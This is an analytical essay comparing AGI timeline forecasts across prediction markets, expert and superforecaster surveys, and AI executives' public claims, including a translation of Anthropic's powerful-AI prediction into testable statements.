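In August 2025, forecasters gave the easier milestone a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose they learned nothing over the next eleven months except that no system had yet qualified. Using straight lines between those points:

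- the original chance by late July 2026 was about 36%, which they must now discard
- the remaining 64% splits in half where the original curve reaches 36% + 32% = 68%
- the original curve reaches 68% in about the middle of 2029

For the easier question, the actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, nearly a year earlier than the calculated date. The same calculation for the harder question gives about the middle of 2034, but the actual median was October 2032. This crude calculation suggests that forecasters became more optimistic about both milestones, even while one date slipped by more than a year and the other barely moved. Both medians then moved sharply earlier between July and October 2026.

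Other forecasts on the site don't suggest much doubt about progress either. In the October reading, forecasters expected the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, to be about 96.5 out of 100.

The easier question probably hadn't resolved in part because nobody had staged the tests. A developer could settle it with a "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria, but one criterion is exploring all 24 rooms of a 1984 video game, and no company has an obvious reason to announce that its model can do that. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote under the early rules. Forecasters therefore have to predict what companies will demonstrate and how three people would vote in a dispute, as well as what AI can do.

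The lower quartile of the October 2026 distribution was 23 September 2026, about a month before the reading, so forecasters were giving at least a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the rules backdate the answer to the day somebody first publicly described the successful system. A forecaster who thinks an existing model would pass if tested should therefore put some probability on the past. But forecasts that nobody has updated would produce the same pattern, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations.

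Forecasters have been too early on this question before. The Decoder once reported a median forecast of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier, but that month passed without a resolution. The reason could be the missing tests or the limits of the technology, and it will remain unclear which until someone tests a current model on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Markets on what companies will announce

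Other platforms ask whether a company will *say* that it has AGI, without requiring a test, so the company's executives choose the definition. Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 64 cents implies a chance of about 64%.

| Market | Statement that counts | Implied chance | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | an official announcement that the company has achieved AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | about June 2026 |
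| Kalshi, OpenAI | an announcement by OpenAI that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | about April 2026 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative that it has created AGI | 12% before 2027 | June 2026 |

The Kalshi prices come from listings on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet. The rules for *When will any company achieve AGI?* require a company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. The rules for *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* specify little more than that OpenAI must make the announcement.

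Polymarket's contract relies on official information from OpenAI and a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* grades those rules C because they name several sources but provide no way to resolve disagreements between them. The price reflects little trading. By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged about $78,000, according to Struct, a site that tracks such markets, compared with $3.15 million for a contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of that month. The previous year's version of the OpenAI contract drew $358,000, and near the end of its run traders were selling "yes" for a tenth of a cent.

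Such a market measures whether a company will use a particular word, which depends partly on capability but also on publicity, legal advice and contracts. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, notes that terms between OpenAI and Microsoft have depended on whether AGI has been "achieved". A company could have a reason to avoid the word despite having good systems, or to use it without them.

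Statements by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, show how little such a claim can mean. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a definition of AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now." He then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last, and put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that he declared AGI's arrival in September, after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model. On a plain reading of the rules, his praise for OpenAI's model should not settle either kind of market, because Kalshi's rules require a company to claim AGI for itself and Huang doesn't represent OpenAI.

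The prices in the "any company" market look odd as a forecast of technology. They imply that if no company has announced AGI by the end of 2028, the chance of an announcement in the following two years is only one in four (9 points out of the remaining 36). It is hard to see why AGI would become so much less likely while AI is still improving. Traders may expect companies to make the claim during the present excitement or not at all, or the later contracts may be badly priced. Either way, I wouldn't treat 64% as the probability that AGI will exist before 2029 under any definition.

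### How much is the criteria and how much the forecasters

Metaculus usually falls between executives and researchers because the date cited is from its harder question. That median, November 2030, is about two years after the end of Amodei's window. The median for the easier question is September 2027, which is inside the window, so the choice of criteria is enough to decide whether the platform appears to agree with executives. Metaculus forecasters may still disagree with Amodei, because the easier question covers SAT maths and an Atari game. Someone who expects a system to manage those in 2027 may think that one matching a Nobel-level scientist is decades away.

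The gap with researchers is much larger. Their HLMI date of 2042 is more than eleven years after the harder question's median, and about ten years after its August 2025 median, which is closer to when the researchers answered. HLMI requires machines to do every task, which is plainly harder than passing four tests, and this could account for some of the gap. But the two Metaculus lists also differ a great deal in difficulty, as one of them includes a robot, and their medians were less than six years apart in the four readings above.

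A better test would be to keep the criteria and change the forecasters. Manifold has a copy of the harder question with identical criteria, and its expected year is about 2036. That is several years later than Metaculus's date, but the two crowds may not disagree, because Manifold reports an average and Metaculus a median. A few forecasts for the late twenty-first century pull an average later but hardly affect a median. The superforecasters who gave 2047 for a similar list in 2022 are a more serious counterexample. Their date suggests that who forecasts, and when, can matter more than the tests, and I suspect this explains more of the researchers' side of the gap than the tests do.

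## The same question put to different groups

To measure disagreement by itself, one has to ask several groups the same question in the same words. Müller and Bostrom made an early attempt in 2012 and 2013, when they gave one short questionnaire to four groups of experts (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The overall median date for a milestone they also called high-level machine intelligence fell between about 2040 and 2050. Later surveys reached people with more varied outlooks, including professional forecasters, economists and staff at AI companies.

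### Experts and superforecasters on LEAP's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to the LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people did those jobs in 2025.
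- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The question counts AGI as arrived when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists. Superforecasters and experts both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

The remaining gap is therefore three years. The typical expert gives the milestone a 25% chance of being reached by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a range of 26 years, so for practical purposes the two groups agree.

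These answers also show that doubts about robots are not the main reason for the experts' late dates. LEAP's definition of AGI does not require a body, yet the experts gave AGI only a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. If they shared the executives' view of desk work and doubted only that machines would soon do physical work such as plumbing, their median should have been close to 2030.

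The word "every" may matter more than the exclusion of physical work. A system that outperforms nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but is a poor diplomat would not qualify. LEAP did not ask when a system would reach that level in most occupations rather than every one, so its results can't show how many years the last few occupations add.

Requiring a majority of the panel to agree could also push the date later. A panelist who expects the technology in 2035 should name a later year if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to accept that it has arrived. In LEAP's first three waves, 187 of the 339 experts were economists or policy specialists, so she would have to predict the opinions of many people who don't work on AI. Some panelists may have skipped that step and given the date when they expect the technology itself. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important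 error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread an earlier LEAP question of this kind, because it was long and complicated and had no reminder of what they were being asked. He recommended asking directly about AI progress and adding separate questions that the Institute can score. The Institute maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings. For AGI, the majority requirement might add a few years, but it seems unlikely to add twenty.

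Superforecasters used to be more cautious than experts about AI progress. In LEAP's first three waves, which began in June 2025, they predicted less progress than experts in 26% of forecasts and more in only 4% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For example, the median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%.

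Experts and superforecasters moved closer together on a question that LEAP asked them in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, because the superforecasters' average rose more.

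### Do people in the industry expect faster progress?

If working on AI makes people expect faster progress, industry employees should predict faster progress than economists do. Murphy and colleagues checked this in LEAP's first three waves by sorting their experts into 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They used 14 questions whose answers clearly indicated faster or slower AI progress. Many asked about several years and several levels of probability, so together they produced 68 forecasts. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on every forecast gave 68 × 6 = 408 comparisons.

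Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If all four groups had held the same views, chance alone would have produced about 20. The extra 12 are weak evidence of real differences between the groups, because the forecasts are strongly correlated. Someone who gives a high figure for self-driving taxis in 2027 will usually give a high figure for 2030 too, so one accidental difference between two groups can appear in several comparisons.

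Murphy and colleagues caution that these groups are small, which makes real differences harder to detect. Their experts were modestly more optimistic than the public. A randomly chosen expert would give a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 times in 100. If industry staff were more optimistic than each of the other three groups by the same margin, a rough calculation suggests that a single comparison between groups of this size would detect the difference only about one time in three. But industry staff appear in 204 of the 408 comparisons, so there should still have been around 70 significant results, more than twice the number Murphy and colleagues found. They could easily have missed a small difference, but probably not a consistent one of that size.

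Experts disagreed far more within professions than between them. A quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would make up 10% or less of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted at least 50%, and their professions explained little of this difference.

This is some evidence against the idea that everyone who builds AI expects it much sooner than everyone else. But it is weaker evidence about the leading companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry employees worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Under a somewhat broader definition, staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave these people extra weight in the headline figures, but not in the 408 significance tests. Extra weight would not remove the bias if the laboratory staff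 who had time for a 44-minute survey think differently from those who didn't.

None of the 14 questions asked for a date for AGI, either. An engineer could agree with an economist about drug sales and taxis in 2030 and still expect AGI ten years earlier than the economist does. When Anthropic's staff and American adults answered the same question about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, their answers were 52 percentage points apart. That comparison is with the public, but it suggests that opinion inside a leading company may be very different from opinion outside it.

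A later study found a sharper difference between groups in their economic forecasts. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a team around the economist Ezra Karger gave the same three scenarios for AI progress to 69 economists, 27 industry specialists, 25 policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The results combine the industry and policy specialists into one group of AI experts. All the groups gave the scenarios fairly similar probabilities, although superforecasters leaned towards slower progress. But when asked to assume rapid progress, only the AI experts expected economic growth of more than 4% a year. That group has only 52 members, nearly half of them policy specialists, so the result doesn't show what industry specialists alone think. If the result holds up, AI experts differ from others more in what they expect AI to do to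 the economy than in how quickly they expect it to improve.

Chief executives are not typical of their industry. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would have had little reason to found a company to build it in the 2010s or 2020s, and would have struggled to raise money for one. Executives also see unreleased systems, as 80,000 Hours points out, and benefit from promoting their own products. An average across 76 employees, most of them from outside the five leading companies, can't show how any of these factors affect executives' forecasts.

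### The same HLMI question, with a twelve-year gap

Two very different groups answered nearly the same question about HLMI at nearly the same time. AI Impacts sent out its latest survey in December 2024. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran its own survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the AI Digest survey, which was mostly about what AI would achieve during 2025 but also covered HLMI.

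Epoch AI, a research group that later analysed the results, quotes that survey's definition, which matches the central sentence of AI Impacts' definition. Epoch AI interprets the survey's definition as including robotics.

| | AI Impacts | AI Digest |
|---|---|---|
| When | from December 2024 | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,580 published AI researchers | 421 people, 73% of whom reported some experience in AI |
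| Recruitment | individual invitations to recent authors | posts on X and a monthly newsletter |
| Median date for HLMI | 2042 | 2030 |

A difference in milestones can explain hardly any of the remaining 12-year gap, which is almost as large as the 14 years between the researchers' date and the end of Amodei's window. AI Impacts also tells respondents to think about feasibility instead of adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Epoch AI mentions no such instructions for AI Digest's survey. If there were none, its respondents had more reasons to give a late date, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

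Part of the 12-year gap may come from the form of the answers. AI Impacts' 2042 figure combines answers from people who gave years with answers from people who gave probabilities, and those who give years tend to name earlier dates. Epoch AI reports the years by which certain shares of respondents expected HLMI, which suggests that these respondents gave years. If so, it is fairer to compare their answers with those of the researchers who gave years, whose figure is roughly 2037, and the gap shrinks to seven years.

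Counting respondents avoids the problem with AI Impacts' pooled curve. About 15% of the researchers who gave years in AI Impacts' 2023 round gave HLMI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers answered more than a year before AI Digest's respondents, and forecasts moved in that time, but probably not by enough to explain the gap of 35 percentage points.

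Self-selection is the obvious explanation. AI Impacts invites people because they have published a paper, whereas AI Digest's respondents came to the survey because they followed a publication about rapid AI progress, so their date of 2030 doesn't represent the opinion of any profession. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were also fairly junior. Although 73% had experience in AI, only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it.

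But this selection helps separate disagreement from differences in definition, because it shows that people who read the same sentence in the same winter can differ by about as much as executives and researchers do in the headlines. Founders of AI companies are self-selected in a similar way, so AI Digest's readers may be a better guide to how an executive would answer the HLMI question than AI Impacts' researchers are.

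The results for 2025 don't show which group's date is better. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. Those with dates of 2030 or earlier were slightly less accurate overall than those with later dates, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Two people can also expect the same test scores and still disagree about HLMI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland, who helped run the survey, had a median for AGI of around 2031, while Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree about whether better scores mean machines are getting closer to doing whole jobs. A more precise definition of HLMI would not resolve that disagreement.

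### The 2022 tournament

The gaps were even larger before ChatGPT. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other risks worked in teams for four months, trying to persuade each other. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. One question asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria:

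- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions well across many fields
- do well on interview-level programming problems
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play

The tournament's definition is similar to Metaculus's but not identical. It takes its first three items from Metaculus's harder question and replaces the robot with the Atari game from the easier one. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, judges it to be between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. 80,000 Hours lists the tournament's definition as the same as Metaculus's, which makes the twenty-year spread in its table look like pure disagreement.

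This correction doesn't make the disagreement any smaller. In the 80,000 Hours table, 2047 was the year by which the superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI, and their median was 2060. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus had medians of 2028 for its easier question and 2040 for its harder one. If Hadshar has ranked the questions correctly, Metaculus forecasters would have put the tournament's list between those years, at least 20 years before the superforecasters' median.

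Within the tournament, everyone answered identical questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| System meeting all four criteria, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| The same, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
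| AI can cheaply and fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much, by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |

Superforecasters and experts still differed by 14 years on the question about the four criteria. Only nine AI experts answered that question, and only five answered the one about Bostrom, so the last column is weak evidence by itself. But the larger group of experts gave similar answers to both.

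Four months of discussion did not bring the superforecasters and the AI experts into agreement. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for the four criteria fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. If the original disagreement had come from people misreading the question, the discussion should have reduced it in both groups.

The last row comes from a survey after the tournament, in which the definition also mattered a great deal. Superforecasters gave even odds that a system would meet the four criteria by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI could fully replace human labour, or change the world as profoundly, by 2070. Hadshar warns that the answers were not very consistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave that version of AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that AGI, left undefined, would arise by the end of 2072.

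### Samotsvety and what has happened since

Less than three months after the tournament closed, another team of successful forecasters gave much earlier dates. Samotsvety (2023) met on 21 January 2023 and forecast when a system would be developed that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. Samotsvety based this definition on a Metaculus question, but 80,000 Hours is again wrong to say it matches the definition in Metaculus's four-part question, because Samotsvety's requires no robot. The team's combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041, according to Future Matters' *#7*. For 2030, Hadshar reports the team's forecast as 31%, and 80,000 Hours reports it as about 28%.

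Samotsvety's median date was 19 years earlier than the tournament superforecasters'. The milestones differed slightly, and it is hard to say which was more difficult, because Samotsvety's required only one test but against a stronger human opponent. Samotsvety also met after ChatGPT had appeared. Still, members of both groups had excellent records on short-term questions, so forecasting skill alone doesn't produce agreement on a date for AGI. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely than the superforecasters, and that people who choose to do so tend to think AI will be important.

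According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered several kinds of risk, so they are a weak test of views on AI. Murphy and colleagues report that both groups significantly underestimated AI progress.

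All of these groups, or people from them, have since given earlier dates. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047 for a system that outperforms leading professionals in every desk job. This milestone looks much harder than the tournament's four criteria, yet their date is 13 years earlier than the tournament's 2060. The real change could be smaller or larger, because LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 and the two panels aren't made up of the same people. The median on Metaculus's harder question moved from 2040 to November 2030 over roughly the same period. Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, now has a median of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

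### No executive's answer to compare

None of these surveys reports an answer from Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk or the head of any other leading AI company. This is the biggest weakness in the evidence, because nobody can directly measure the remaining gap between executives and researchers without such answers.

LEAP's panel may have included an executive, but readers can't tell. It includes 12 people from *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, whom Murphy and colleagues spread among the four professions, and results are reported by group. Murphy and colleagues also say that the leaders' public claims can't be compared directly with LEAP's questions.

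Amodei's published window, which ends in mid-2028, is compatible with very different answers to the HLMI question. If he thinks a country of geniuses in a datacentre would soon master robotics, he might answer 2030, as AI Digest's respondents did, and 12 of the 14 years between him and the researchers would be real disagreement. If he expects physical work to take another decade, he might answer 2038, which would leave only four years of real disagreement. His answer to AI Impacts' question, as worded, would show which is closer to his view.

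## Executives' claims rewritten as testable statements

There are no survey answers from executives to use, but one can rewrite their claims as testable statements and find out how likely others think they are. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had already asked its LEAP panel about a "rapid progress" scenario that resembles some of the executives' claims. In both cases an outsider had to decide what the executives meant, and a stricter or looser reading would have given a different gap.

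### What the executives said

For the first LEAP report, Murphy and colleagues collected dated statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The last row of this table adds Amodei's June 2026 essay.

| Who and when | Milestone | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | "increasingly likely" |
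| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | about 100% |
| Amodei, January 2025 | better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "will" |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | by January 2029 | "probably" |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | all the cognitive capabilities humans have | 2030 to 2035, possibly the lower end | "maybe" |
| Musk, August 2025 | AI and robots have replaced all jobs | 2030 | "about right" |
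| Amodei, June 2026 | powerful AI | mid-2027 to mid-2028 | likely, if scaling laws hold |

No two rows describe the same milestone, even where the speaker is the same. Amodei's two milestones sound similar, but being better than almost everyone is a much lower bar than outdoing Nobel laureates in their own fields. A system could know more biology than 99% of people and still know less than an ordinary biology graduate.

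Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but Hassabis's prediction falls outside that range. He predicted five to ten years from August 2025, which means August 2030 at the earliest, close to the Metaculus median of November 2030 for the first general AI system. Measuring the gap from that range for executives as a group therefore leaves out the head of one of the leading companies. Hassabis still expects AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts, who give their own version of it only about a 20% chance by 2039.

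Musk is the only one of the four who attached a number to his confidence, and he has come closest to dating one of the researchers' milestones. If machines have replaced every worker by 2030, they can presumably do every occupation, which is what FAOL requires. The researchers' latest date for FAOL is 2098, so the remaining gap on this nearly matched milestone would be 68 years. Relying on that figure would be unwise, because Musk was replying to another user's post on social media, and his first deadline in the table has already passed without success.

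At least one executive, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, says that AGI already exists. But the definition he accepted was so loose that someone could agree with both him and the researchers who expect HLMI in 2042.

### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic's claim is the best one to rewrite as a testable statement because the company has published a definition and a date. Greenblatt knows of no other AI company with an official AGI timeline, although OpenAI has announced a goal of automating AI research by March 2028.

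Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use everything a remote worker can use, including video calls, a mouse and a keyboard. It carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

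How confident Anthropic was about the date is less clear. Greenblatt found four versions:

- In the essay, Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.
- In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- The same submission stated that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.
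- Anthropic's blog post about the submission gave the strongest version, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

The blog post attributes that last claim to Amodei's essay, which made a weaker one. The first version of the prediction is almost impossible to refute, since someone who gives powerful AI a 10% chance by 2026 could say the same. The last version seems to imply a probability above 50%. Greenblatt reads the third version as implying perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029, and so probably a fairly high chance by the middle of 2027, though he thinks it could still be consistent with only 25% by early 2027.

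Greenblatt took as a working assumption that Anthropic saw a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt knows of nobody else at Anthropic who expects powerful AI that early, though he thinks many of its staff expect it only somewhat later.

In June 2026, Amodei replaced "late 2026 or early 2027" with mid-2027 to mid-2028 and added the condition about scaling laws. The near end of the window moved at least six months later, and the far end more than a year. The two statements were fifteen months apart, so Anthropic's date has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. That alone doesn't make the forecast a bad one, because a median normally moves later when time passes without the event.

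### Greenblatt's three tests

There is no agreed way to measure whether a machine is smarter than a Nobel laureate. Greenblatt therefore asks what work such a machine could take over, and infers three tests from Amodei's description:

- **AI research.** The system could keep AI progress going at least as fast as people do, with virtually no human help.
- **Other research.** In most relevant fields, it could do virtually all the remote work at any one company or laboratory, or at least at the large majority of them.
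- **Office work.** It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The system wouldn't have to do all of this at once, because there might not be enough computing power. Greenblatt guesses there would be enough to automate more than a quarter of remote white-collar work in the United States, if regulation allowed it and companies used the computing power for that.

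Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously can't do any of these things at the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since he reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. The rule does not settle mixed results. A system that automates AI research but not law or accounting would meet one test out of three, and both Anthropic and its critics could claim to have been right. Greenblatt regards the first test as the minimum that Anthropic predicted. It is also the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies, because the companies will try to automate their own research as soon as they can.

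Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. In odds, the two positions are:

- Greenblatt: 0.06 / 0.94 ≈ 0.064, or about 1 to 16
- Anthropic, as he reads it: 0.50 / 0.50 = 1, or even odds

The remaining gap is 44 percentage points, or a factor of 16 in the odds. If Anthropic meant 25%, the gap shrinks to 19 points, or a factor of about five in the odds. Over half of the gap in percentage points therefore depends on whether the claim is read as "will emerge" or "could emerge".

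If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, that will be mild evidence against Anthropic's view. That outcome was 94% likely on Greenblatt's view and 50% likely on Anthropic's, so a reader who had found the two equally credible should then give Greenblatt's a weight of 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.50), or 65%. If it has arrived, that will be strong evidence against Greenblatt's view, because the same calculation gives Anthropic's a weight of 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06), or 89%. Greenblatt also considers a miss only mild evidence against Anthropic and warns against updating too hard on a single one.

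### Why Greenblatt expected a miss

Greenblatt's main reason was that powerful AI by early 2027 would require progress much faster than existing trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. Greenblatt extended METR's trend and expected systems at the end of 2026 to complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Automating all the engineering at an AI company would take much more than that, and he thinks powerful AI could come years later.

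He also thought that the trend overstates how close AI is to full automation. Real work inside an AI company is messier than METR's tasks, and METR compares systems with good engineers, whereas full automation requires beating the best. The last skills that AI lacks may also be the hardest to teach. He considered a breakthrough large enough to break the trend unlikely, because by his count such breakthroughs come roughly once a decade.

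The counterargument he took most seriously is that the trend is young. Eighteen months before he wrote, AI systems could hardly do software engineering on their own, and by late 2025 they were fairly good at it. Another eighteen months at that pace might be enough for full automation, regardless of the trend fitted to a few years of data. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers at AI companies more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

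Anthropic had made few predictions that could test its view sooner. In 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. As Greenblatt understands it, the 90% forecast failed, though he calls the situation complicated. One LEAP panelist called it "a fantastic dud", but remembered it as covering all coding in the United States, which the sentence Greenblatt quotes does not say.

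The rewritten claim about AI-written code is testable, but even if it had come true, it would have shown little about powerful AI. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when, by Greenblatt's estimate, it was probably writing most of the code they committed.

### How 2026 compares with the two forecasts

To get earlier tests, Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a comparable system appears in September 2027, six months after Anthropic's date. In late 2025 the world was about four months behind that scenario, so events that take 27 months in the scenario would have to fit into 17 to meet Anthropic's date.

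On that compressed schedule, AI would usually succeed at day-long engineering tasks by March 2026, two-week tasks by June and many-month tasks by September. Greenblatt himself expected something close to day-long tasks only by December.

In May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the model's time horizon at 80% success as three hours and six minutes, about what Greenblatt's trend predicted for the best systems at the end of the year. In his extrapolation, three hours at 80% corresponds to 16 hours at 50%, which he halves to estimate performance on real tasks inside an AI company. By that rough conversion, AI could manage day-long tasks in May, about seven months ahead of Greenblatt's forecast and two months behind the schedule for March 2027. To stay only two months behind, however, it would have had to go from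 one-day tasks to two-week tasks by August.

Greenblatt said in advance that if progress by June 2026 matched the compressed schedule, he would give powerful AI about a 15% chance of arriving by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. The evidence from May falls between his forecast and the schedule, so by his rule, his estimate for early 2027 should have risen, but to less than 15%.

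Greenblatt's figure for mid-2028 is more useful because that date is the end of Amodei's new window. Amodei calls powerful AI likely by then if scaling laws hold, which presumably means more than 50%. Greenblatt would have given less than 25%. A gap of at least 25 points therefore remains for the same milestone and date, although Amodei's probability would be somewhat lower without the assumption that scaling laws hold.

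ABC News reported that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled, which may have narrowed this gap. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If AI labour alone caused the doubling, automation at Anthropic has gone much further than he expected. But the company may also have had more computing power and more staff, either of which would speed up development.

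### How far the translation can be trusted

The three tests are Greenblatt's inferences, and he invites correction if he has misread Anthropic. He rejects the reading that Amodei meant a single brilliant worker, without the variety of thinking found in a large organisation, because a "country of geniuses" suggests a society of minds. A system like that single worker could do any one job but would need a lot of human help to run a whole research company. It would be an easier milestone, and Greenblatt's probability for it would presumably be higher than 6%. He also allows that "powerful AI" may cover a range of capability, with the date referring to the bottom of the range and the famous description to the middle or top.

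His 6% already includes some weight for the view he is criticising, because he made allowance for people who predict very early dates, including Amodei. Without that allowance, his figure would have been lower and the gap wider.

Greenblatt is also not representative of researchers in general. He thinks powerful AI is more likely than not within ten years, or by late 2035, and worries that society isn't preparing for it. LEAP's experts give their own version of AGI about a 40% chance by 2050. If someone who shares much of Anthropic's outlook gives its prediction 6%, a typical researcher would probably give it less. So if Anthropic meant 50%, the 44-point difference between its estimate and Greenblatt's probably understates the gap between Anthropic and typical researchers.

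### LEAP's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute took the opposite approach. It wrote three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, without trying to capture any one executive's words, and asked its panel about all three. Murphy and colleagues print them in full:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | nearly all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | no human freelancer outperforms AI |
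| Research | good literature reviews, few new ideas | fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | years of work done in months or less, "game-changing" technologies |
| Writing | respectable short stories | novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Pulitzer-calibre novels |
| Cars | no car that drives itself everywhere | robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | also off-road, and 99.9% safer than people |
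| Household robots | load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | in any American home, as fast as most people | in any home in the world, including plumbing repairs |
| Average expert's answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

The scenarios describe what the technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts if the computing costs no more than a suitable professional would earn in the same time and the system is about as reliable as people who do the work for a living. Panelists had to choose the scenario that matched best overall, even if some areas moved faster than others.

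The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and half of the experts answered between 10% and 30%. One panelist thought the last three years could lead to highly autonomous systems within another five, while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

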